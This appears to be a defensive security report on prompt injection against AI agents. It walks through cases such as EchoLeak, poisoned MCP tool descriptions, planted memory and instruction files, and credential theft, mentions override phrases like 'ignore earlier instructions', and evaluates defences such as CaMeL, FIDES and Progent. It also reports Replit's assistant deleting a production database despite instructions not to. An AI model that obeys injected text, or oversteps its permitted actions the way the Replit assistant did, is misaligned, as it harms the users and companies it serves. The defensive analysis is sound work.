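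| Case and assumed task | What the attacker controlled | What changed | Credentials | With ideal credentials | Better identity controls would have |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift: serving customers' Salesforce integrations | Salesloft's code repositories, then Drift's cloud environment | Nothing in the agent | Valid but stolen | Fails | Prevented it |
| EchoLeak: answering from an employee's mailbox, files and chats | An email | Prompt | Valid | Still works | Changed nothing |
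| GitHub issue: reviewing one public project's issues | A public issue | Prompt | Valid but too broad | Fails | Prevented the leak |
| GitHub issue: tracing a crash through public and private code, then replying | A public issue | Prompt | Valid | Still works | Changed nothing |
| WhatsApp: sending the user's messages | An MCP server | Tool description | Valid | Still works | Helped attribute it |
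| postmark-mcp: sending a company's email | An npm package | Tool code | Valid | Still works | Changed nothing |
| MemoryTrap: setting up a repository | A package's installation script | Memory and settings files | Valid | Still works | Changed nothing |
| Outside text saved to memory: ordinary office work | A page, email or tool result | Memory | Valid | Still works | Changed nothing |
| MINJA: answering many users from a shared store | An ordinary user's questions | Memory | Valid | Still works | Helped attribute it |
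| Codex in Downloads: sorting files | An AGENTS.md file and an npm package | Instruction file | None needed | Still works | Reduced the damage |
| Claude Code in Downloads: sorting files | A CLAUDE.md file and a server | Instruction file, then settings | Valid but copied | Works in part | Reduced the damage |
| OpenCode: connecting to a remote MCP server | The MCP server | Command run by the harness | None issued yet | Still works | Changed nothing |
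| Plugin4Shell: updating an approved plugin | The plugin's repository | Plugin code | Valid | Still works for the plugin's author; fails for someone who stole the author's login | Prevented only the takeover |
| Docker Sandboxes: running an approved kit | An agent kit | Address to which the proxy sent the key | Valid but leaked | Fails | Prevented the theft |

The attack still works in nine of the fourteen rows, but that count doesn't show how often such attacks happen, because researchers publish new attacks rather than familiar ones such as logging in with a stolen password.

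### Entries open to dispute

The Docker entry overstates what identity controls would have changed, because a developer could not easily have obtained a key bound to its holder. According to the OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026), direct access to most model APIs, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic, still required a plain API key in March 2026. Some companies therefore run a gateway solely to keep those keys away from their agents.

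In the Codex case, the damage after installation depends on whose account the package runs under. NIST objects to agents that run as the local user, because they can impersonate the user and have broad access. If Codex had its own account, the attacker's code would still have run, but it could not have opened files reserved for the developer. A separate account would have done little against MemoryTrap, because the agent's account would still own Claude Code's memory and settings.

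The two "helped attribute it" entries also overstate how much identity controls would have helped. In the WhatsApp case, a separate identity for the agent would have shown that the agent, not the user, sent the message. A certificate would have identified the server that supplied the tool description. To link the message to that server, an investigator would still need a copy of the altered description, and MCP only recommends that clients keep logs. MINJA's attacker needs an account, so a memory store that records who supplied each entry could identify that account. It could not do this for a stranger whose web page ends up in an agent's memory, because the stranger has no account.

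### Permitted actions, code execution and faulty checks

In EchoLeak, the WhatsApp attack and most of the memory attacks, the agent misused actions it was permitted to take. In postmark-mcp, the tool misused actions it was permitted to take. A narrower token reduces what the agent can misuse, but it must still allow the actions the agent needs for its job, and those can be misused too.

In the cases of OpenCode, Plugin4Shell, MemoryTrap and the package that Codex installed, the operating system ran code under the user's account without involving an authorisation server. Credentials matter once that code looks for keys to steal. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes a campaign called s1ngularity, in which a script in malicious npm packages searched for SSH keys, cloud settings and tokens. If the developer had an AI coding agent installed, the script had the agent do the search.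 Better credentials would not have stopped the script from running, but it would have found less worth stealing.

Other products, like Docker's proxy, have had faults in the authorisation machinery itself. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-64651* (2026) describes a package that connects OpenCode to a sandbox and passes tool requests to the host. The package accepted the file path of an approved helper script in a process's command line as proof of identity, although any process can include that text. Untrusted code in the sandbox could therefore look up secrets or deploy software on the host without the model proposing a tool call. Progent had a similar fault when it derived permissions from a summary that an attacker had influenced.

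Identity specialists are the right people to repair such checks, so these cases support investment in identity work. Buying better tokens would not fix the problem, because a check that ignores the destination will let even a perfect token go to the wrong place.

### The case for identity first

NIST's Fisher and Galluzzo start from companies' existing habits, such as leaving API keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. No matter how an attacker gets in, shared, long-lived credentials with broad permissions let the attacker go further and stay longer.

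The OpenID Foundation calls credential sharing the most pressing threat to agents. Its members report that private equity firms have assistants that log in to email and SharePoint as one of the partners, and that insurers have agents that decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. Members also found a production system whose agent tokens lasted four months, but the Foundation recommends minutes for most operations. It argues that even a model that resisted every injection would be at risk if it had excessive privileges or used credentials nobody could audit.

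Tight permissions also help when there is no attacker. In 2025, Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* reports OWASP's point that an attacker would exploit the same permissions through injection. A credential that could not delete the database would have prevented the deletion, whether it came from the agent's mistake or an attacker's injection.

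Improving credentials is also practical. A company whose agents still use employees' passwords can fix that now, because the standards for better credentials largely exist, whereas nobody knows how to make a model reliably ignore injected instructions. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension for permissions more precise than ordinary scopes. It also mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development for tokens that carry the original authority along a chain of agents so that each delegation can narrow it.

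### What a permission does not show

A reader objected in a comment below NIST's post, "Permissions control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission." Another reader points out that a company authorises an agent at one moment, and the agent may later change tools, delegate to another agent or find a different route to its goal. The work can depart from what the user wanted even when every identity is known and every authorisation is valid.

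The table supports both arguments, but in different rows. Overbroad access explains the leak in the simpler GitHub case. Copied credentials explain Drift, Docker and the token theft from Claude Code. No verdict in the table depends on expiry alone, so short credential lifetimes, which feature in most advice on agent identity, matter less here than scope and binding. They would matter more for keys left in old files.

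In the nine rows where the attack still works, shared, long-lived or broad credentials were not the cause. The second GitHub row is the clearest, because the task itself requires every permission that the attack uses. (Authorisation tied to the task can be narrower, but someone still has to work out what the task requires.)

For some agents, it isn't clear what the ideal credentials would be. The OpenID Foundation gives the example of an assistant in a chat channel whose twelve members have different permissions. If the assistant has only the permissions that all twelve share, it may be of little use. If it has all their permissions combined, any member can ask it for information that only a colleague is allowed to see.

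The OpenID Foundation doesn't claim that identity controls stop injection. It says that OpenID Federation, its system for establishing trust between organisations, does not address injection, and refers readers to NIST's work on adversarial machine learning. Its public summary, *OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security* (2026), makes the stronger claim that the most urgent risks are failures of trust rather than technical failures. That description fits postmark-mcp, where companies trusted the wrong developer, but not OpenCode or Docker Sandboxes, whose flaws were technical.

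The Foundation also wants agents to use only tools whose signed descriptions trace back to a trusted authority. As with signed plugins, this rule would have stopped the WhatsApp attack only if the authority had reviewed each new description before signing it.

### How OWASP divides the risks

In December 2025, OWASP published a list of ten risks for agents. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) gives a known incident for most of them. The descriptions below draw on *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by one of the list's leaders.

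| Entry | What goes wrong | OWASP's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | Outside text gives the agent someone else's aim | EchoLeak |
| 2. Tool misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully | Amazon Q, a coding assistant |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | The agent inherits or leaks more authority than it should have | Leaked credentials in general |
| 4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A tool, prompt or server that the agent loads is malicious or altered | GitHub MCP |
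| 5. Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | AutoGPT, an early open-source agent |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | False stored information affects later work | An attack on Gemini's memory |
| 7. Insecure inter-agent communication | An attacker forges or alters messages between agents | None named |
| 8. Cascading failures | One agent's error spreads to others | None named |
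| 9. Human-agent trust exploitation | A convincing explanation leads a person to approve harm | None named |
| 10. Rogue agents | The agent departs from its purpose | Replit's deleted database |

Only the third entry in the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026* (2025) is chiefly about identity, although authenticating messages would also address much of the seventh. One or two entries out of ten does not mean that identity accounts for a tenth or a fifth of attacks. According to the project, more than 100 experts and practitioners helped to develop the list. They were choosing critical risks, and each entry counts once however many incidents it covers.

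The entries also overlap. OWASP places the GitHub attack under the supply chain, although Invariant Labs found no fault in GitHub's server. Sotiropoulos's slides describe an agent that treats a tool's output as guidance and then acts with its own credentials, which would fit the first two entries just as well. Prompt injection has no entry of its own, but Help Net Security reports that OWASP links it to six of the ten.

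OWASP's list is useful for checking whether a defence covers a type of attack. *Why Your AI Agents Need an Identity Layer* (2026), published by the identity software vendor Auth0, calls an identity layer the best way to stop goal hijacking and tool misuse. But in EchoLeak, OWASP's example of goal hijacking, Copilot leaked data by using the victim's valid permissions. Sotiropoulos concludes from EchoLeak that zero trust, which means verifying every request, still matters but is not enough on its own.

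### Incident records

OWASP has used incident data for its separate list of risks in language-model applications. ReversingLabs reports that for the edition published in August 2026, the project collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Cyber Security News reports that practitioners' votes made up about 75% of the ranking and the incidents about 25%.

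Practitioners ranked prompt injection as the biggest LLM risk, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP attributes the low count to security teams' hard work against injection, which leaves fewer successful attacks to reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would be just as low if few attackers had tried, and the data cannot separate these explanations.

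Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity, quoted by the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), says that votes and incidents matched most closely on excessive agency, now ranked third. Excessive agency means that a model has too many functions, too many permissions or too much freedom to act without approval. The match is some of the better evidence for the identity-first view, though permissions are only one of the three causes.

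Counts of security advisories are no better a measure of attacks. OWASP's June 2026 report on agents tracked 53 projects and found the most advisories, 57, for the workflow platform n8n, followed by 22 for Claude Code. OpenClaw had published 602 by mid-May but is not in the top five, so the ranking must depend on which projects OWASP tracked and when it counted.

### Injections on the public web

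In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, an archive of monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages each. Google first looked for phrases common in injections, such as instructions to ignore earlier instructions. Gemini then judged whether the text was out of place on the page, and people checked the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, often articles about prompt injection.

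Many of the real injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business or requests for AI systems to stay away. One sent AI readers to a page that never finishes loading. A small number were meant to steal data, and some contained commands to delete the reader's files, though Google thought these commands were unlikely to work. Google found no significant use of the advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

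Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no absolute numbers, so the rise could be from 100 to 132 or from 100,000 to 132,000. The snapshots also vary in size, and Google does not mention correcting for this. At that rate, the number would triple in a year, but three months is a short period to extrapolate from.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, supply the missing counts for one snapshot. They searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive, some 1.2 billion addresses, for 3,963 phrases. After reviewing 27,860 matches, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. Such pages were therefore rare in this snapshot, although Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes the open web as slowly filling up with traps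 for AI agents.

Site operators had placed about 81% of these injections on their own sites, often in technical headers that browsers do not display. Only 220, under 2%, were in comments or other posts by users. In a larger set that included results from two other search services, the most common template was a request for random numbers.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested the injections in 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages. The models followed the injected text in at most 8% of trials, and smaller models that received the page as plain text had the highest rates. When the page kept its structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. A model that only summarises can do less harm than an agent with tools, and these rates do not show how often such an agent would take a harmful action.

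Both searches find only injections that contain known phrases. Aim's email to Copilot contained none of those phrases, and neither search covered private email or the descriptions that MCP servers send. The counts are therefore a minimum for crude attacks on public pages and provide very little evidence about careful attacks on a particular company.

### Attempts, demonstrations and losses

The injections on public pages are attempts at most, and many of the people who wrote them only wanted to amuse themselves or protect their content. The AGENTS.md file on the computer of Forever's customer was a more serious attempt, which security software stopped. Researchers demonstrated EchoLeak, the GitHub and WhatsApp attacks, MemoryTrap and the flaws in OpenCode, Plugin4Shell and Docker Sandboxes, but nobody has confirmed a victim of any of them.

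The known losses involved different methods. Drift's attacker used stolen tokens, and the thieves who took over Instagram accounts exploited a missing check. The s1ngularity and postmark-mcp attacks relied on malicious packages, though the number of postmark-mcp victims is still a guess. In March 2026, attackers stole the token used to publish LiteLLM, a package many agent frameworks use to connect to models, and uploaded two versions with a backdoor. Help Net Security reports nearly 47,000 downloads in three hours.

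None of these losses depended on a hidden instruction in something an agent read, which is a good reason for a company to fix credentials and packages first.

The thefts also differ in how easy they are to notice. Drift's attacker left a trail of unusual network addresses, but a victim of EchoLeak might have seen almost nothing. A company that doesn't record what its agents read before they act may be unable to tell whether it has already lost data through an injection.

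## Restricting what untrusted data can make an agent do

Developers cannot yet make a model ignore all injected instructions, and filters catch only some of them. Developers can instead assume that some injections will succeed and limit what a misled agent can do. The simplest limits are rules about which abilities an agent may combine. More precise limits rely on tracking where each piece of data came from and who may see it.

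### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining three things in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally that an attacker could use to steal the data. Any web request counts as external communication, even one that only loads an image. The agents in the EchoLeak and GitHub attacks had all three.

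The trifecta covers only data theft, as Willison (2025) acknowledged in *New prompt injection papers*. If an email leads an assistant to delete its user's files, the attacker doesn't need to get data out. An assistant with no outside connection avoids the trifecta but can still delete the files.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers deletion as well. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

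- **A.** It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B.** It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C.** It can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three properties and the agent cannot start a new session with an empty prompt, the agent needs supervision by a person or another reliable check. An agent may also change which properties it has during a session. For example, it could browse the web first, then lose its outside connection before it opens internal systems.

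The rule misses some harm from agents that have only properties A and C. Suppose an agent manages the issues on a public software project and has no access to private data. The rule allows it to run unsupervised, but a planted issue could lead it to close everyone else's bug reports. If the project counted as a sensitive system, so would almost anything else an agent can change. Willison made the general objection in a comment on *New prompt injection papers*, writing that untrusted input and the ability to change state can be harmful even without private data. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and warns that agents that satisfy it can still fail.

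Memory creates another gap because the rule applies to one session at a time. A session that opens no outside content may still load a note that an attacker planted in an earlier session, and the developer has to remember to count that note as untrusted input.

The support agent from the first section has all three properties, since it reads strangers' tickets, opens customer records and sends email. Removing property A would confine it to trusted senders, but a support desk has to read tickets from strangers. Without property B, it could give only generic answers. The company could remove property C by having staff approve every email, but they would have to approve forty a night.

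### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control limits what can be done with each piece of data instead of limiting the whole agent. Each piece has an integrity label, which marks the data as trusted or untrusted depending on who could have written it, and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) work out how to apply this long-established method to agents.

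An output takes the combined restrictions of its inputs. If a model or tool produces an output from inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, then

integrity(output) = trusted if every input is trusted, otherwise untrusted

readers(output) = readers(*x*₁) ∩ … ∩ readers(*x*ₙ)

The symbol ∩ keeps only the people who are on every list. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a prompt influenced a model's answer, so the answer takes the combined label of the whole prompt.

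Before each tool call, ordinary code then makes two checks:

- **The integrity check** allows a consequential call, such as a payment, only if the decision to make it and all its arguments come from trusted data.
- **The reader check** allows a call that sends data only if every recipient may read that data.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* illustrates the reader check with a leak that involves no attacker. Alex asks an agent to answer his email. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who is not yet allowed to see the figures, has asked about them. After the agent has read both emails, only people allowed to read both may read what it writes: {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}. The agent therefore cannot send Marco the answer on its own.

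The same rules apply to the support agent as follows:

| Step | Integrity of the prompt afterwards | Who may read what the agent writes next |
|---|---|---|
| A staff member asks the agent to handle the tickets | Trusted | Anyone |
| The agent reads the attacker's ticket | Untrusted | Staff and the attacker |
| The agent reads another customer's record | Untrusted | Staff only |
| The agent tries to email the attacker | Untrusted, so the integrity check refuses | Staff only, so the reader check refuses |

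Either check would have stopped the leak, because the labels record that the ticket and the other customer's record both went into the email.

However, these rules also stop the agent from doing its job. Customers write all the tickets, so the integrity check blocks every reply. Once the agent has read tickets from two customers, neither is allowed to read what it writes next, so the reader check blocks replies to them too. To be useful under these rules, the agent has to keep untrusted text out of the prompt it uses to choose its actions.

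### CaMeL: a program written before the data arrives

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, does this with two models. Willison had proposed the basic division in 2023. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026) and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), two papers that build on CaMeL, it works in these steps:

1. A planning model receives the user's request but no untrusted data. It writes a Python program to carry out the request.
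2. An interpreter runs the program and makes its tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, such as a client's name in an email, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it, and keeps this record as the program combines values.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tool, its arguments and their origins against a policy.

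For the support agent, the planning model might write this program:

```
for ticket in overnight_tickets():
    record = customer_record(ticket.sender)
    reply = quarantined_model("Answer this complaint", ticket.text, record)
    send_email(ticket.sender, reply)
```

Because the program is written before any model reads a ticket, the attacker's paragraph can change the wording of one reply but cannot add a line to the program or fetch another record. The quarantined model that reads the attacker's ticket sees only the attacker's own record, so it cannot disclose anyone else's data.

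The policy check is needed when the planning model writes a worse program, such as one that gives the quarantined model all forty records at once. The attacker is then not permitted to read the reply, so the interpreter blocks it. The policy for email would let untrusted text influence the body of a message but not the recipient, which comes from the ticket system's record of who logged in.

The usual test for such systems is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack settings. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) gives the main result from the 2025 CaMeL paper. With OpenAI's o3, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. No attack covered by CaMeL's threat model succeeded.

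CaMeL reduces task completion much more when the model is weaker. *ATrust* (2026) reports a rerun with Claude 3.5 Haiku in which the undefended agent completed 61% of tasks under attack and the agent with CaMeL completed 37%. In the travel setting, CaMeL reduced completion from 51% to 5%. Attacks succeeded about 11% of the time overall against the undefended agent. With CaMeL, they never succeeded in three of the settings. In travel, they succeeded 0.7% of the time with or without CaMeL.

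A planning model that cannot see the data has to anticipate everything the program will need, which is harder for a weak model. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that the loss will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. Both models in these tests are now old, so a current model may lose less.

### FIDES

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the planning model chooses its next call after each result. If a tool returns something that would make the prompt untrusted, FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model still receives the trusted parts of the result, such as a system-generated date, and can change its plan in response. CaMeL's planning model, by contrast, commits to a program before it has any results.

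FIDES can also let the planning model learn a little from untrusted text by asking the quarantined model a question with a fixed set of answers. A choice among *k* answers carries at most log₂ *k* bits, so sorting a ticket into one of eight categories reveals at most three bits, too little to hold an instruction. A policy can allow the agent to act on such an answer but not on free text. The support agent could sort all forty tickets this way and notice that five complaints have the same cause. An attacker could still get their own ticket into the wrong category.

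In the AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent without checks. AgentDojo's own scoring counted three successes against FIDES with its policy checks on, but Costa and colleagues inspected these and discounted them for reasons such as the policy permitting the action. Their count of zero therefore refers to attacks that break the policy. They also labelled as untrusted exactly those fields that the benchmark's attacks use, and a real company has no list of the fields attackers will use.

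The next table shows how many tasks the agents completed when nobody attacked them.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |
| Average | 84% | 42% | 50% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same checks. A company that has no checks today would care more about the fall from 84% to 50%. A better model helps here too. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks, up from 41%, and its average lead over the ordinary agent grew to 16 points. These results do not show whether FIDES or CaMeL is better, because the two were tested with different models.

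### Later designs and leaks that labels miss

No successor from 2026 is clearly the strongest. The newer designs address different gaps, and according to Narisetty and colleagues, as of June nobody had run a standard test of such systems with attackers who adapt to each defence.

CaMeL's policies check one call at a time. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a formal language for rules about a whole run. The company could then require that every ticket eventually gets an answer, which would catch an attack that makes the agent drop a complaint. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* extends CaMeL to several agents that work together, where an injection in a database that one agent reads might otherwise spread to the rest.

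Garby (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, identifies a flaw in how CaMeL tracks data. Suppose a program sets a value to "no" and changes it to "yes" if a customer's account is overdue. If the account is not overdue, the change never runs, and CaMeL does not attach the account's label to the value, even though the "no" reveals the account's status. Garby argues that neither CaMeL nor FIDES gives a sound guarantee for agents that write and run arbitrary code.

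CaMeL's developers demonstrated two similar leaks, one of which an attacker triggers by causing an error. Costa and colleagues accept that an observer may learn something by seeing which calls FIDES makes. Blocking this completely would leave an agent barely able to act on confidential data. These leaks reveal much less at a time than an email containing a customer's whole record, so they are a poor reason to reject the designs.

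### Authorisation tied to a task

A company can also restrict what the agent may do without labelling its data, most simply by checking every tool call against rules for the current task. Progent does this by having a model list the calls that the user's request justifies. It can run as a proxy between an existing agent and its tools, so developers don't have to rebuild the agent as they would for CaMeL. In tests reported in its own paper, Progent cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%.

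Narisetty and colleagues repeated the test on a subset of tasks with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Progent cut successful attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. They then wrote an attack that presents the harmful action as an approved step, so that the model that updates Progent's rules would allow it. This attack succeeded less often, in 2.6% of cases, perhaps because its milder wording made the agent less likely to follow it. With Progent, the agent completed 27% of tasks, down from 45%, and needed about 15 times as many model calls. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which develops security tools based on this principle, and their paper has not been peer reviewed. They tested only one such attack on one weak model, so the result is little evidence of what a determined attacker could do.

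Rules about tool names and arguments would not stop the support agent's leak. The attacker is a customer with an open ticket, so the agent is permitted to email them, and the body of the email can be any text. Narisetty and colleagues note that Progent's proxy does not track where the data in an argument came from.

Identity standards are moving in the same direction. Three mechanisms could carry a description of the task to the services that the agent calls:

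| Mechanism | What it carries | Use for the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rich Authorization Requests | A structured description of the access requested, in place of a broad scope | A token for answering one named ticket |
| Transaction tokens | The original task and requester, passed along a chain of services | A billing service can refuse records unrelated to the ticket |
| Signed record of intent | The user's request, with a signature that reveals any change | A service can confirm that staff, and not a ticket, made the request |

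With these, the access decision from the first section keeps its form but its context contains more:

*decision*(requester, action, resource, context + task + origins and readers of the data) → allow or deny

Task-bound tokens extend the identity layer by letting it issue and check a description of the task. The layer still cannot track where data came from, because only the harness can record which texts went into an email. The mail server would have to trust the harness's labels, which would be worthless if an attacker controlled the harness.

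OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) observes that a valid credential does not establish which actions the agent may take. Someone has to specify the permitted actions separately, and users rarely specify them fully. *ROPE* (2026) sorts 57 AgentDojo tasks by how much the request specifies. The request fully specified the task in 25 cases, left some values open in 26 and left the choice of action open in 6. Attacks on undefended agents succeeded most often in the last group, at 78% on average, though six tasks is a very small sample.

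The support agent is asked to handle the overnight tickets, a request that leaves almost every detail unspecified. A signature would prove who made the request but would not show what a reply may contain. The company's developers have to add the rule that a reply may contain only the recipient's own data. A model could instead derive the rule from the request, but it would have to guess, and it must not read the tickets while doing so.

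### Work that the checks block

Some users want an agent to follow instructions in a document, which these designs are meant to prevent. In 5% of office tasks, but about 43% of Slack tasks and 44% of banking tasks, Costa and colleagues found that the right sequence of calls depends on the data the agent reads. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES blocks most of the resulting actions, such as scheduling a payment, because an attacker might have written the file.

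The usual answer is to ask the user to approve the exception, which brings back the weaknesses of human approval. Narisetty and colleagues consider this the deepest open problem, since nobody has a principled account of which of these tasks a system can make safe. Microsoft's sample policy for Teams messages at least reduces the number of questions by allowing a call if the prompt is trusted or if every recipient is already allowed to read the content. Otherwise, it asks the user and names the people who would gain access. Staff can judge this far more easily than whether a shell command is safe.

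### Policies and labels that people have to write

Microsoft's experimental gateway for MCP shows how much work labelling takes. For each tool, a developer has to define the format of its results, write a function that carries labels from inputs to results, and write a policy or choose a standard one. Microsoft suggests deriving default labels from the annotations that servers already provide, but a malicious server can supply false annotations.

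Labelling mistakes leave gaps. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) warns that if a developer forgets to label a tool, the company's version of FIDES treats that tool's data as trusted and public. A stricter default would be safer, but it would block more work until someone labelled every tool. The GitHub labels mark everything in a private repository as trusted, but employees may paste outsiders' bug reports there. If a staff member pastes a customer's email into a request to the support agent, any attacker's text in it also becomes part of the trusted request.

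Policies can also be incomplete. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tests limits on delegation by assuming that the model has already obeyed the attacker, so its results don't depend on how persuasive the attack was. It attributes four of the cases it examined (22%) to a pair of actions missing from the policy, which the enforcement code applied as written.

### False data and bugs beneath the interpreter

An attacker can also make false claims without breaking any rules. If a ticket falsely claims that a parcel never arrived, the agent may apologise and offer a replacement, as it should for an honest customer. Labels show who made the claim but not whether it is true. In an example from Costa and colleagues, an email makes the quarantined model return an empty summary. CaMeL explicitly excludes attacks whose only effect is misleading text from its scope, although a staff member who acts on a misleading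 summary could do as much damage as the agent.

Bugs in the harness can bypass the policy check. CaMeL's interpreter would have had nothing to check in the OpenCode case, and in MemoryTrap it could have checked only the command that started the installation. An attacker who can run code alongside the interpreter and label store may also be able to alter the labels.

### Adoption by late 2026

In May 2026, Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Developers turn it on with a few lines of configuration and can choose whether to hide untrusted text from the main model or only label it. Microsoft demonstrates it on an agent that handles GitHub issues. A malicious issue leads the agent to read a file of secrets. Reading the file marks the session as private, so the framework stops the agent from posting a public comment.

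Microsoft and GitHub have also added experimental labels to GitHub's MCP server and experimental checks to the GitHub Copilot command-line agent. These releases show that information-flow control can work in ordinary products, but users have to turn the features on, and the checks cover only some tools from GitHub's MCP server. Microsoft plans to propose standard labels to the MCP community.

Tool-call checks that do not use data labels are easier to adopt. In *Agentao*, Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) describe an open-source harness that checks each proposed action against permission rules and records the decision. They do not claim that it formally guarantees safety.

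### A layered design for the support agent

The support agent needs several controls, because each one leaves failures that another has to cover.

| Layer | What the company does | Failure it covers | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Gives the agent its own identity and a short-lived token bound to it | A thief reuses the agent's credentials, as at Drift | Misuse by the agent itself |
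| Fixed program | Lets the planning model read the staff member's request but no tickets | A ticket changes which actions the agent takes | A ticket changes the wording of its own reply |
| Reader check | Sends an email only if the recipient may read everything that went into it | One customer's data reaches another | Lies that contain no private data |
| Limits on promises | Has staff approve refunds and replacements above a set value | False claims that stay within policy | Small frauds |
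| Restricted memory | Saves only procedures that staff wrote, along with their origin | A planted note affects later sessions | Outside text that staff paste in themselves |
| Reviewed tools | Pins tool descriptions and code, and installs harness updates quickly | A tool changes after approval, or an attacker uses a known bug | Code that was malicious when the company reviewed it |
| Sandbox and credential proxy | Lets the agent reach only the ticket system, customer database and mail server, and keeps keys outside | A bug beneath the interpreter lets an attacker run code | Misuse of those three services |
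| Filter | Screens tickets and alerts security staff | Crude or repeated attacks | A carefully worded ticket |
| Origin log | Records which tickets and records went into each email | A leak that nobody would otherwise notice | The leak itself |

Because the fixed program's loop handles one ticket at a time, the harness can also request a separate token for each ticket, valid only for that customer's record and address. The customer database then enforces the separation between customers too, so a mistake in the reader check no longer exposes the other thirty-nine records. The agent can still spot common causes, because a separate step sorts the tickets into fixed categories for staff to read.

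A company that cannot build all of this should start with a separate session and token for each ticket, which don't require label tracking. The reader check becomes worth adding when the agent has to use several customers' data together, such as when answering a complaint about an order that two of them shared.
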